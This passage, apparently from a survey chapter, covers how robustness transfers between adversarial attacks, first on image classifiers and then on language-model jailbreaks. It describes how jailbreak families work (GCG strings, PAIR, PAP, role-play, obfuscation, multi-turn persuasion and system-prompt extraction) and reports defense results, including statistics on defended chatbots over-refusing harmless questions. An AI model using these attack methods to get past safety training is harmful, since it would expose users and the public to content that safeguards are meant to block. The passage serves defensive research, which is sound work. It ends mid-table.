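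In their follow-up study, Kang and colleagues matched the attacks more precisely. They measured an attack's difficulty by the best accuracy that adversarial training on it can reach, which is also the figure they use to scale the score for unforeseen attacks described earlier. By this measure, an $L_\infty$ attack of size 8 (66.9%), a simulated fog of size 2,048 (68.4%) and a striped noise pattern called Gabor of size 400 (66.2%) are about equally hard. They then chose six strengths for each attack to match the difficulty of the six $L_\infty$ strengths as closely as possible. The match is still rough at the highest strengths, where a network trained against fog classifies 64.7% of fogged images correctly and one trained against the JPEG attack gets 1.1% right under that attack.

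A classifier trained against one attack can be less robust to the same type of attack at a different strength. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary adversarially trained networks perform substantially worse when the attack strength in testing differs from the strength in training.

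### Training on one attack alone

In the 2019 grid, training against strong elastic bending (a budget of 4 or more) generally raised accuracy against strong bending and lowered it against every other type of attack. This held across the whole range of strengths, so mismatched strengths can't explain it.

Kang and colleagues conclude that robustness to one attack can hurt robustness to others. But this describes the effect of making elastic training stronger, and a network trained on strong elastic attacks can still do better than one with no adversarial training. In the follow-up study, as the elastic training budget rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against $L_\infty$ attacks fell from 37 to 36 to 31. An undefended network scored 7.3 against $L_\infty$ attacks, so transfer was still positive, at about 24 points, after the strongest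 elastic training.

Stronger $L_\infty$ training can similarly reduce protection against other attacks. Kang and colleagues found that the average score on the six unseen attacks peaked at 42.3 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4, then fell to 31.8 at a budget of 32, still above the undefended network's 14.0. Between those two budgets, the score against $L_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have missed the decline.

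They suggest that fitting the training attack makes the network generalize less well. Part of the loss comes from lower accuracy on clean pictures, which fell from 83.9% to 70.8%, because a network that misreads more clean pictures will also misread more attacked ones. If only clean accuracy had changed and the attacks had kept the same success rate, the average score would have fallen to about 35.7. It fell to 31.8, so the unseen attacks also became somewhat more effective.

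Training on $L_2$ attacks generalized more broadly than training on $L_\infty$ attacks. In the 2019 grid, it gave slightly lower accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others. In the follow-up, the best $L_2$-trained network averaged 50.7 on the six unseen attacks, compared with 42.3 for the best $L_\infty$-trained one.

Geometry may explain some of this. An $L_2$ budget of 2,400 is enough to change all 150,528 numbers by about 6 each, so it allows every $L_\infty$ change up to that size, along with many changes concentrated in fewer numbers. An $L_\infty$ budget of 16 lets no number change by more than 16. The $L_2$-trained network therefore trains on a wider variety of changes, and some of its success against $L_\infty$ attacks isn't transfer, because its training budget already allowed those attacks.

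### Two attacks that no classifier can resist

Better training may not be able to remove these trade-offs. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that they are unavoidable in one simple model of data.

Each example in the model has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \quad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

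The weak features are independent once the label is fixed. Each is normally distributed around $y\eta$ with a standard deviation of 1, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose, for illustration, that $p_0$ is 0.95, $\alpha$ is 2 and $d$ is 10,000. Then $\eta$ is 0.02, and a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all 10,000 averages $+200$ or $-200$, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

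An $L_\infty$ attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.04 here. That is enough to move the average of each weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so that together they point to the wrong label, but far too little to flip the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2. That is exactly enough to flip the strong feature from $y$ to $-y$, but it hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is about 200.

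| Accuracy of a classifier (%) | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack | $L_1$ attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Uses only the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 | 49.9 |
| Always answers +1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

No combination of the features works against both attacks. After the $L_\infty$ attack, an example with label $+1$ has a strong feature that looks like $+1$ and weak features that look like $-1$. An example with label $-1$ is statistically identical after the $L_1$ attack, which flips its strong feature to look like $+1$ and leaves its weak features looking like $-1$. Any answer that is right for one is therefore wrong for the other.

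To turn this into a proof, let $p$ be the probability that a classifier answers $+1$ on this mixture, and let $q$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ on the opposite mixture, with a strong feature that looks like $-1$ and weak features that look like $+1$. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$A_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p + (1-q)\big], \qquad A_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[q + (1-p)\big], \qquad A_\infty + A_1 = 1$$

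The accuracies add up to 1 whatever $p$ and $q$ are. An attacker who chooses the best change for each example does at least as much damage. This proves the theorem that any classifier's average error rate against $L_\infty$ changes of size $2\eta$ and $L_1$ changes of size 2 is at least one half, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

The result depends on both attackers having enough budget to reverse their features completely. Tramèr and Boneh describe other settings of the model in which one classifier can resist both attacks. They note that their data are much simpler than real pictures, but suspect real networks are vulnerable because these networks learn superficial patterns that resemble the features in the model.

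The theorem applies to every classifier, regardless of its training, so it limits joint defenses too and doesn't depend on which attack came first. It also shows how negative transfer could arise. With the invented numbers, a classifier trained on clean data would rely mostly on the weak features, because together they are more accurate. Training against $L_\infty$ changes would push it toward the strong feature, which the $L_1$ attacker can flip. If it went from using only the weak features to using only the strong one, its accuracy under the $L_1$ attack would fall from 97.6% to zero.

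A second theorem covers small rotations and shifts of the picture, which can move the strong feature to any of $N$ places. A classifier that ignores those places loses the feature it needs to resist $L_\infty$ changes, while one that relies on the strong feature fails when the attacker moves it among the weak ones. The lower bound on the average error approaches one half as $N$ grows.

### The same attacks on real pictures

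Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 test pictures. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network withstands every type of attack in that row.

| Pictures | Training | $L_\infty$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No attacks | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
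| MNIST | $L_\infty$ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | $L_1$ only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | $L_2$ only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST | All three jointly | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | No attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_1$ only | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both jointly | 65.7 | 62.5 | – | 61.1 |

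On MNIST, training on $L_\infty$ attacks made little difference to $L_1$ robustness, which went from 12.4% to 12.1%, and training on $L_1$ attacks gave no protection against $L_\infty$ attacks. But training on $L_1$ attacks greatly improved $L_2$ robustness, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, $L_1$ training raised $L_\infty$ robustness by 53.4 points, while $L_\infty$ training raised $L_1$ robustness by only 16.4. No network trained on a single attack became clearly worse than the undefended one, so these results are evidence that protection can fail to transfer, but they don't show that the training does harm.

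The joint rows show how much robustness a network loses when it is trained against several attacks at once. If there were no trade-off, one CIFAR-10 network could withstand both attacks on up to 66.2% of pictures, the lower of the two specialists' scores. The jointly trained network withstood both on 61.1%. On MNIST the gap was wider, with 52.4% compared to a possible 71.8%. So the trade-off also exists on real pictures, but it is far milder than in the theorem.

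A researcher who tested the MNIST networks only with gradient-based attacks could see transfer where there is none. Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. Against a gradient-based $L_2$ attack, the network trained only on $L_\infty$ changes kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on $L_2$ changes. The $L_\infty$-trained network kept 14.0% accuracy against an $L_2$ attack that used only the network's answers.

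Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in the network's first layer. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the training attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the layer had learned filters that stay inactive until a pixel exceeds 0.3. Most pixels in these pictures are pure black, so an $L_\infty$ attack can't push them past that threshold. An $L_2$ attack can push a few of them past it, but the gradient is zero below the threshold, so gradient-based methods can't find which pixels to change. The network had fitted its defense to the exact limit of its training attack. The jointly trained networks learned the same defense, which helps explain their poor results on MNIST.

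### Wider maps of transfer

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) later tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It corrected for attack difficulty in much the same way as Kang and colleagues. The best defense had an average score of 67.76, about two thirds of what a small network trained directly on each attack would achieve. But every defense failed almost completely against at least one attack. The highest score any defense reached on its own worst attack was 3.30.

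Elastic attacks, which bend the picture, were the hardest to defend against, and no defense scored above 38.48 on them. Dai and colleagues also followed networks during training on perceptual attacks, which make changes that a model of human vision rates as small. As training went on, the average score generally rose, but the worst-case score fell, solely because of the elastic attacks. As in Kang's experiments, more training on one kind of attack made networks somewhat less robust to a very different kind. Larger networks often do better against the attack they trained on, but they tended to score lower across the full set of attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they have seen.

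More recent networks still have this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower against the worst of several attack types than against $L_\infty$ attacks alone. The $L_\infty$-trained networks were consistently weakest against $L_1$ attacks.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a CIFAR-10 network that already had $L_\infty$ training and trained it on one attack for three more passes through the data. They then measured how its robust accuracy changed against eleven attacks, including fog, snow, blur and a wood-grain pattern. They did this with each of the eleven as the training attack.

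Some attacks were much more useful to train on than others. Training on Gabor noise improved robustness to many other attacks, while training on JPEG or wood-grain attacks reduced robustness to many. The effect of one attack on another also depended on which was used for training. Further $L_\infty$ training raised $L_2$ robustness by 7.7 points, but $L_2$ training lowered $L_\infty$ robustness by 10.5. The changes sum to −35.5 points, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of interference between attacks. However, the average across the 121 combinations is only about −0.3 points, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

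The network had already learned to resist $L_\infty$ attacks, so when $L_2$ training lowers that resistance, the network is forgetting. We can't conclude from this that $L_2$ training would harm an undefended network. In Kang's experiments, networks trained on $L_2$ attacks from the start resisted $L_\infty$ attacks almost as well as networks trained on $L_\infty$ attacks. Three passes is also very little training. Training on one of the attacks even lowered robustness to that same attack, which Wang and colleagues attribute to instability early in fine-tuning. They call the fine-tuning sequential but don't make clear whether each run started again from the same network. If each run continued from the previous one, the later results would also reflect training on the earlier attacks.

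Clearer evidence of harm comes from a test on deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fake. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors on clean pictures mixed with pictures altered by one or more of three attacks. The attacks had the same $L_\infty$ limit but differed in how they searched for a damaging change. On faces from the same collection as the training pictures, the attacks' average success rate fell from 85.7% to 31.5% after training on the single-step attack alone, and to 20.2% after training on the many-step attack alone.

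On faces from another collection, training on the single-step attack made the detectors more vulnerable than they had been with no adversarial training, raising the attacks' average success rate from 53% to 66.1%. The detectors had become slightly better at telling real from fake in clean pictures from that collection, so a general decline doesn't explain the result, but a shift in their threshold for calling a picture fake might explain it. The test changed the source of the pictures, and the average includes the attack used in training, so the result doesn't measure transfer from one attack family to another. It does show that adversarial training can leave a system worse off when conditions change, as Casper and colleagues also found for their image classifier under unseen attacks.

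### Training on several attacks together

Adding a second attack to training helped little in the follow-up by Kang and colleagues. For each picture, they computed both attacks and trained on whichever produced the larger error. Joint training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks raised the best average score on six unseen attacks from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Combining $L_\infty$ with elastic attacks was worse. Adding $L_\infty$ training with a budget of 8 to elastic training with a budget of 4 lowered the score against elastic attacks from 81 to 65.

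A defense trained on two attacks can also fail more often when an attacker blends them. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on both $L_\infty$ pixel changes and small rotations and shifts, but not on blends of the two. The best network classified 65.7% of pictures correctly under whichever of the two attacks was worse. When they combined weaker versions of both, such as half the usual rotation with half the usual pixel change, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same kind of blend lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

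Training on a wider variety of attacks does help, at least against the attacks included. Wang and colleagues trained on 21 attacks, one at a time, favoring those that had recently improved robustness to themselves and to others. After ten passes through the data, average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen from 33.5% to 51.8%. Choosing the attacks at random gave 51.4%, so most of the gain came from the variety. When they added attacks to the training in groups, average robustness across all attacks rose steadily. But adding a group of edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered robustness to another group not yet included in the training.

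Joint defenses are still improving, from a low level. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network with several specialized parts and a component that chooses which of them handle each picture. On the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, it withstands $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks all at once on 18.23% of pictures, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method in its comparison. On 100 categories of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 37.52%.

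Only one of these experiments, by Wang and colleagues, deals directly with the order of attacks. They compared cycling through the 21 attacks in a fixed order with choosing them at random. The fixed cycle did slightly worse on CIFAR-10, at 51.2%, and about three points worse on a set of house-number pictures. This doesn't test for first-exposure bias, because the cycle repeats and the attack that comes first gets no lasting advantage. None of these studies compared copies of a classifier trained on attacks in opposite orders.

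## Does training a language model on known jailbreaks protect it from new ones?

Attacks on an image classifier all change a picture's pixel values. Jailbreaks vary much more, though they all contain a harmful request. One adds gibberish to the end of the request, another hides it in a cipher, and another turns it into a story. A model that trains on jailbreaks could learn to recognize the request in any disguise, or it could learn to spot only particular disguises, which would help little against a new one.

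### The main families of jailbreaks

An optimized string is a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) that an attacker adds to a harmful request. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, starts with arbitrary tokens. It uses the model's gradients to find single-token replacements that should make a compliant reply more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. PEZ, UAT, AutoPrompt and GBDA also search with gradients. BEAST builds a string one token at a time without gradients, keeping the most promising candidates.

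Role-play attacks tell the model to act as a character with no restrictions. Related attacks set the request in a hypothetical or educational scenario, or imitate a system command that turns off the safety rules.

Rewording attacks stay in plain language but change how the request is phrased. PAP rewords the request using a fixed list of persuasion strategies. PAIR has a second language model write a prompt, read the target's reply and revise the prompt, and TAP adds a branching search to this process. The change can be as small as putting the request in the past tense, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion do in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024).

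Obfuscation makes the request hard to read, for example by encoding it, replacing letters with digits or translating it into another language. The attacker hopes the model will decode the request without applying its safety training.

In multi-turn persuasion, the attacker opens a conversation with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful request in small steps, often building on the model's replies. PAIR also takes several rounds, but it sends the target a fresh prompt each time instead of continuing a conversation. None of the training experiments below tested true multi-turn attacks, so their results may not apply to such attacks.

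How well a family of jailbreaks works depends a lot on the model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested 50 prompts from each family on seven models that anyone can download. Obfuscation drew a harmful or partly harmful reply 62% of the time, hypothetical framing 53%, role-play 14% and undisguised requests 8%. But role-play worked 62% of the time on Mistral-7B and only 2% of the time on two of the Llama models. These rates are rough, because another language model judged the replies and a preliminary human check found much less harm. The judging model itself rated only 7% of the replies to obfuscation as fully harmful. Still, models differ so much before any extra training that it is hard to judge the training's effect from a score measured only afterwards.

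### Transfer between string attacks

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer in language models, though only among attacks that insert strings. They used two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of size. The Qwen2.5 models they used are newer and more capable, and range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

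They turned these models into classifiers by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of a single task. The six tasks included spotting spam, telling good film reviews from bad ones and choosing the less harmful of two chatbot conversations. In a seventh test, they measured whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful questions, but they didn't adversarially train those versions. All the transfer results therefore come from classifiers, for which success is easy to measure.

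During adversarial training, Howe and colleagues sampled from a growing pool of attacked texts, favoring those that were recent or still caused large errors. They also strengthened the attack as the model improved, increasing GCG's search from 8 steps to 64. They trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60 to keep the computation similar across model sizes.

Against GCG itself, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The protection also held against a GCG search of 128 steps, twice as long as any in training. Accuracy on clean texts usually stayed the same or rose.

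The first transfer test exposed models trained against GCG to BEAST, a weaker attack. Models of every size became much more resistant to BEAST, roughly in proportion to their resistance to GCG, and the gains showed no sign of leveling off.

Training on a weak attack gave less protection against a strong one. The weak attack adds ten random tokens and redraws them until the model makes a mistake or the attacker's budget runs out. Training on it lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple rules, so they learn something just from seeing odd text at the end of a prompt. Large models already resist GCG somewhat better and need harder examples to improve. The result is similar to that of Goodfellow's experiment, in which training on random noise hardly helped.

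The other tests kept GCG but moved the string, which had always come at the end of the text in training. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The size a model needed also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the new position when classifying spam, but not in the harder task of comparing chatbot conversations for harm. When the attacker put the string at the start, training with it at the end didn't reliably protect models of any size. This test took a lot of compute, so Howe and colleagues ran it only once per model.

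To a person, gibberish at the start of an email and gibberish at the end look like the same trick, but the classifiers had evidently learned something narrower than "ignore gibberish". Larger models generalized better, but only up to a point. Dai and colleagues, however, found that larger image classifiers tended to score lower across their full set of attacks.

Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation spent on training, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling theirs. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attacker switched to a new method or position. This disadvantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it.

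### From strings to rewording

Chatbots have to resist attacks that differ from each other much more than GCG and BEAST do. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues introduced an early defense, R2D2, along with the HarmBench test suite. R2D2 trains a chatbot on GCG strings that are updated throughout training. The training makes harmful replies less likely and refusals more likely, and it includes ordinary chat data to keep the model useful. It takes over 100 hours of GPU time for a model with 7 billion parameters.

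*MixAT* (2025) compares R2D2 with several other defenses on one chatbot, Zephyr-7B. All columns but the last give attack success rates in percent, so lower is better. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack in the full set succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | PAP | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
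| GCG strings (R2D2) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| PAP rewordings | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Shifted embeddings (CAT) | 12.5 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT plus GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Training on GCG stopped every GCG attack, but 65% of PAP attacks still succeeded, and training on PAP did roughly the reverse. Both attacks can be resisted, since a model trained on either one resists it almost completely. Training on one attack also gave some protection against the other. Training on GCG lowered PAP's success rate by 22.5 points, and training on PAP lowered GCG's by 30. The figures are multiples of 2.5 points, so each is probably based on 40 requests, which is enough to distinguish 0% from 55% but not 55% from 65%.

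With either defense, 77.5% of requests were vulnerable to at least one attack, so training on a single attack family gave limited protection against an attacker who could try every method.

Training on GCG strings stopped PAIR far better than it stopped PAP, which is surprising because both attacks reword requests. The last column of the table may explain this. It shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football. R2D2, the model trained on GCG strings, answered only a third of them, so some of its apparent transfer may come from refusing more requests of every kind. The model trained on PAP answered 94%, which makes its 30-point gain against GCG better evidence of real transfer.

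However, training can make a model refuse many more harmless questions without protecting it against some attacks. On another chatbot, Llama 3 8B, CAT training cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, and the share of harmless questions the model answered fell from 98% to 48%. But TAP succeeded just as often as before, and PAIR's success rate rose from 67.5% to 70%.

CAT, short for continuous adversarial training, skips the slow search for actual text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and CAT shifts those numbers directly, much as an image attack shifts pixels. This is cheap, but most shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real text. The MixAT method starts from a PAP rewording and shifts its embeddings. In the notation of the min-max objective, the attacker's allowed inputs become

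$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{MixAT}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewordings of the request $x$, and $\delta$ is a shift no larger than $\epsilon$. Some training batches use the original request instead of a rewording.

MixAT let through 12.5% of GCG attacks without training on any GCG strings. Most of that protection probably comes from the shifted embeddings, since CAT alone did equally well. But CAT alone let through 55% of PAIR attacks and training on PAP alone let through 15%, while the combination let through none. Training on two kinds of attack therefore protected against a third kind better than training on either alone. MixAT again caused over-refusal, with Zephyr-7B answering 74% of the harmless questions and Llama 3 8B only 40%. Adding GCG strings to the training made the model somewhat more robust,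 but took about eight times the computation and lowered the share Zephyr-7B answered to 56%.

One defense in the comparison, RPO, did leave a model more vulnerable to some attacks. RPO optimizes a fixed piece of text to place in front of the user's prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, it roughly halved PAIR's success rate but raised GCG's from 47.5% to 60% and that of human-written jailbreaks from 82.5% to 100%. If each figure is based on 40 requests, the increase for human-written jailbreaks is seven requests. That is hard to dismiss as chance, although a table this large is more likely to contain one striking result by chance. RPO is also a different kind of defense from adversarial training, so this is weak evidence about what adversarial training does to a model.

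### Training on a single source of prompts

Obidov and colleagues report much stronger transfer in their 2026 tests of AttentionSwitch, the small add-on to a frozen chatbot described earlier. They trained separate versions, each on 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, with the harmful prompts all from one source. They then measured how often five chatbots rejected nine types of attack. The average rejection rate was 96.4% after training on plain harmful requests, 98.3% after training on human-written jailbreaks and 97.2% after training on GCG strings, compared with 71.2% without a defense.

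These averages depend on the choice of attacks, and six of the nine are optimized strings. For the version trained on GCG, five of the eight other attacks are close relatives of GCG. The individual results are therefore more informative, especially for the two chatbots that were most vulnerable to begin with. The table gives the percentage of attacks rejected, out of 235 prompts of each type.

| Chatbot | Harmful training prompts | Human-written | GCG | PAIR |
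|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | No defense | 43.8 | 58.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Plain requests | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Human-written | 98.7 | 96.2 | 98.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | GCG | 89.8 | 97.0 | 83.4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | No defense | 48.9 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Plain requests | 85.1 | 94.5 | 89.4 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | Human-written | 95.7 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | GCG | 87.7 | 93.6 | 87.2 |

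Transfer between attack families was large here even without averaging. Training on human-written jailbreaks raised OpenChat's rejection of GCG from 35% to 92%, and training on GCG raised its rejection of PAIR from 30% to 87%. The distance between families still had some effect, as training on human-written jailbreaks protected against PAIR prompts, which are ordinary language, better than training on gibberish did. On the other three chatbots, every version rejected at least 96% of PAIR prompts.

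Training on plain requests, without any jailbreaks, protected the chatbots almost as well as training on jailbreaks did. OpenChat rejected 94.5% of GCG attacks after training on plain requests and 93.6% after training on GCG, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the protection in the GCG rows therefore can't come from the GCG examples themselves. Experiments on transfer between jailbreaks need this control, because without it researchers may credit an old attack with protection that a few plain requests would have given.

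The result makes sense given how AttentionSwitch works. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, it uses a fixed set of examples and doesn't change the model's weights. It selects 20% of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and learns to multiply each one's output by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the text. The add-on has on the order of 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in the model, so it has little capacity to memorize how particular attacks disguise a request. It is trained toward refusals that the undefended model already gives to harmful requests, so it probably strengthens an existing tendency to refuse instead of teaching the model to recognize an attack.

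This add-on hardly increased over-refusal. The three versions refused between 10% and 11% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with about 9% for the undefended chatbots. Chatbots conventionally fine-tuned on 30 examples rejected a similar share of attacks, 96.1%, but helpfully answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless prompts.

Conventional training can also make a chatbot worse at refusing. Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on 60 harmless prompts and 60 harmful ones drawn from all three sources. Its rejection rate fell from 95% to 76% against PEZ and from 94% to 69% against GBDA, neither of which was in the training data. It also fell from 91% to 80% against GCG, which was in the training data. The fine-tuning had damaged the model as a whole, since its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped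 from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would give. AttentionSwitch caused no such loss with the same prompts, so the choice of attacks didn't cause it.

### Letting the attacker respond

The nine attacks in that test came from a fixed set of prompts. Obidov and colleagues also optimized GCG and PAIR attacks directly against each defended chatbot, one of the fair tests described earlier. The chatbots used the version of AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests, so both attacks were new to it.

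On average, the five defended chatbots rejected 93.8% of PAIR attacks when the prompts were fixed and 81.5% when PAIR could adapt to the defense. For GCG, the rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9%. Without the defense, the chatbots rejected 48.9% of PAIR attacks and 69.5% of GCG attacks, so the protection still clearly carried over to the adaptive attacks.

Some rejection rates fell sharply, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek's rejection rate for GCG fell from 92.8% to 71.5%. Llama 3.1 rejected 98.3% of fixed PAIR prompts but only 78.3% of adapted ones. It had rejected 71.5% with no defense, so its gain from training shrank from about 27 points to 7, and the 7-point gain could be due to chance. Testing on a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks shows whether a defense generalizes to existing prompts, but attackers can write new ones after seeing the defense.

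### Narrow and broad training data

The defenses above were mostly trained on one or two kinds of attack. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, tested whether training on a wider mix helps. They trained chatbots to summarize the answer they would give, check that summary against a safety policy, and then reply or refuse. A jailbreak can hide a question's intent, but the answer usually reveals it.

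Cao and colleagues trained one version of their chatbot, built on Qwen2.5-7B, on 63,000 examples whose jailbreaks all came from one collection, WildJailbreak. They trained a second version on 80,000 examples that also included jailbreaks made with PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer, which generates variations on human-written templates. They then tested both versions on attacks that neither had trained on. Two of these attacks, TAP and ReNeLLM, adapted their prompts to each chatbot. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it inside another scenario.

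Measured by Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, the broader mix raised the share of safe replies from 74.4% to 85.6% against TAP and from 73.8% to 84.7% against ReNeLLM. With two other automated judges, the gain was also 11 points against TAP but only 4 points against ReNeLLM. Against DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction, 97.8% of the narrow version's replies were already safe, which left almost no room for improvement.

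The broader version also had 17,000 more examples, but quantity probably explains little of its advantage, because 500 examples worked about as well as the full set in another test. Similarity between attacks is a more likely explanation. TAP works much like PAIR, which was in the broad mix, and safe replies under PAIR rose by 26 points. A varied training set may help partly because it is more likely to include an attack similar to a new one. That is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that variety protects a model against attacks unlike any in its training data.

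Having the model draft and check its answer improved safety against TAP attacks far more than the broader mix of jailbreaks did on top of that. An earlier chatbot, trained on 262,000 WildJailbreak examples without the drafting step, gave safe replies to only 40.6% of TAP attacks. Drafting and checking raised that to 74.4% with narrow data. But against GPTFuzzer, the earlier chatbot was 99% safe by one judge's ratings, while the narrow-data drafting version was only 75% safe.

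Adding reinforcement learning that rewards safe drafts and safe answers raised the share of safe replies under TAP to at least 97%, according to all three judges. Cao and colleagues limited TAP's search to save time, so an attacker who searches longer might succeed more often.

The broadly trained chatbot answered 96.4% of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 94.4% before training, so none of the improvement came from refusing more harmless requests. Its training data contained about 29,000 harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, along with about 23,000 harmful ones, so the model couldn't do well by refusing whatever looked like a jailbreak. On Llama 3.1 8B, a more cautious rival defense, STAIR-DPO, gave safe replies to 82% of attacks on average but answered only 64% of the XSTest questions.

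### Leaving out a whole family

None of the jailbreaks in that training data were optimized strings, so GCG tests the trained model against a new type of attack. On 50 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 62% of GCG attacks and the broadly trained version to 100%, according to Llama Guard. The other two judges scored the trained version at 96% and 98%. However, the attack searched for strings that would make the reply begin with "Sure", and the trained model normally begins with a fixed sentence about planning its answer. An attacker who aimed for a harmful summary followed by a favorable safety check might succeed more often.

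*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gave it. Each time one of four attack families was left out of its training data, AdvGuard still caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in that family, with no false alarms.

This transfer is nearly perfect, but the problem is easier than detecting jailbreaks. All four families are meant to extract the same thing, so a detector that learns to recognize that goal can catch a new method of pursuing it. Attackers can use jailbreaks to request anything a model should refuse, from malware to weapons, and many harmless questions touch on the same subjects.

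## What does a model learn when it is trained to refuse a known jailbreak?

A model trained to refuse known jailbreaks may learn to recognize the harmful request or only the framing around it, such as a role-play scenario. A high score on those same jailbreaks doesn't show which it learned.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Imagine a bakery whose chatbot should answer customers' questions but keep the bread recipe secret. Customers discover that the chatbot gives the recipe away if they ask for it in a pirate story. The bakery trains the chatbot to refuse these stories and to keep answering ordinary questions about opening hours. Two different rules fit this training perfectly:

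| Message | Correct reply | Rule 1: refuse requests for the recipe | Rule 2: refuse pirate stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate story asking for the recipe (in training) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
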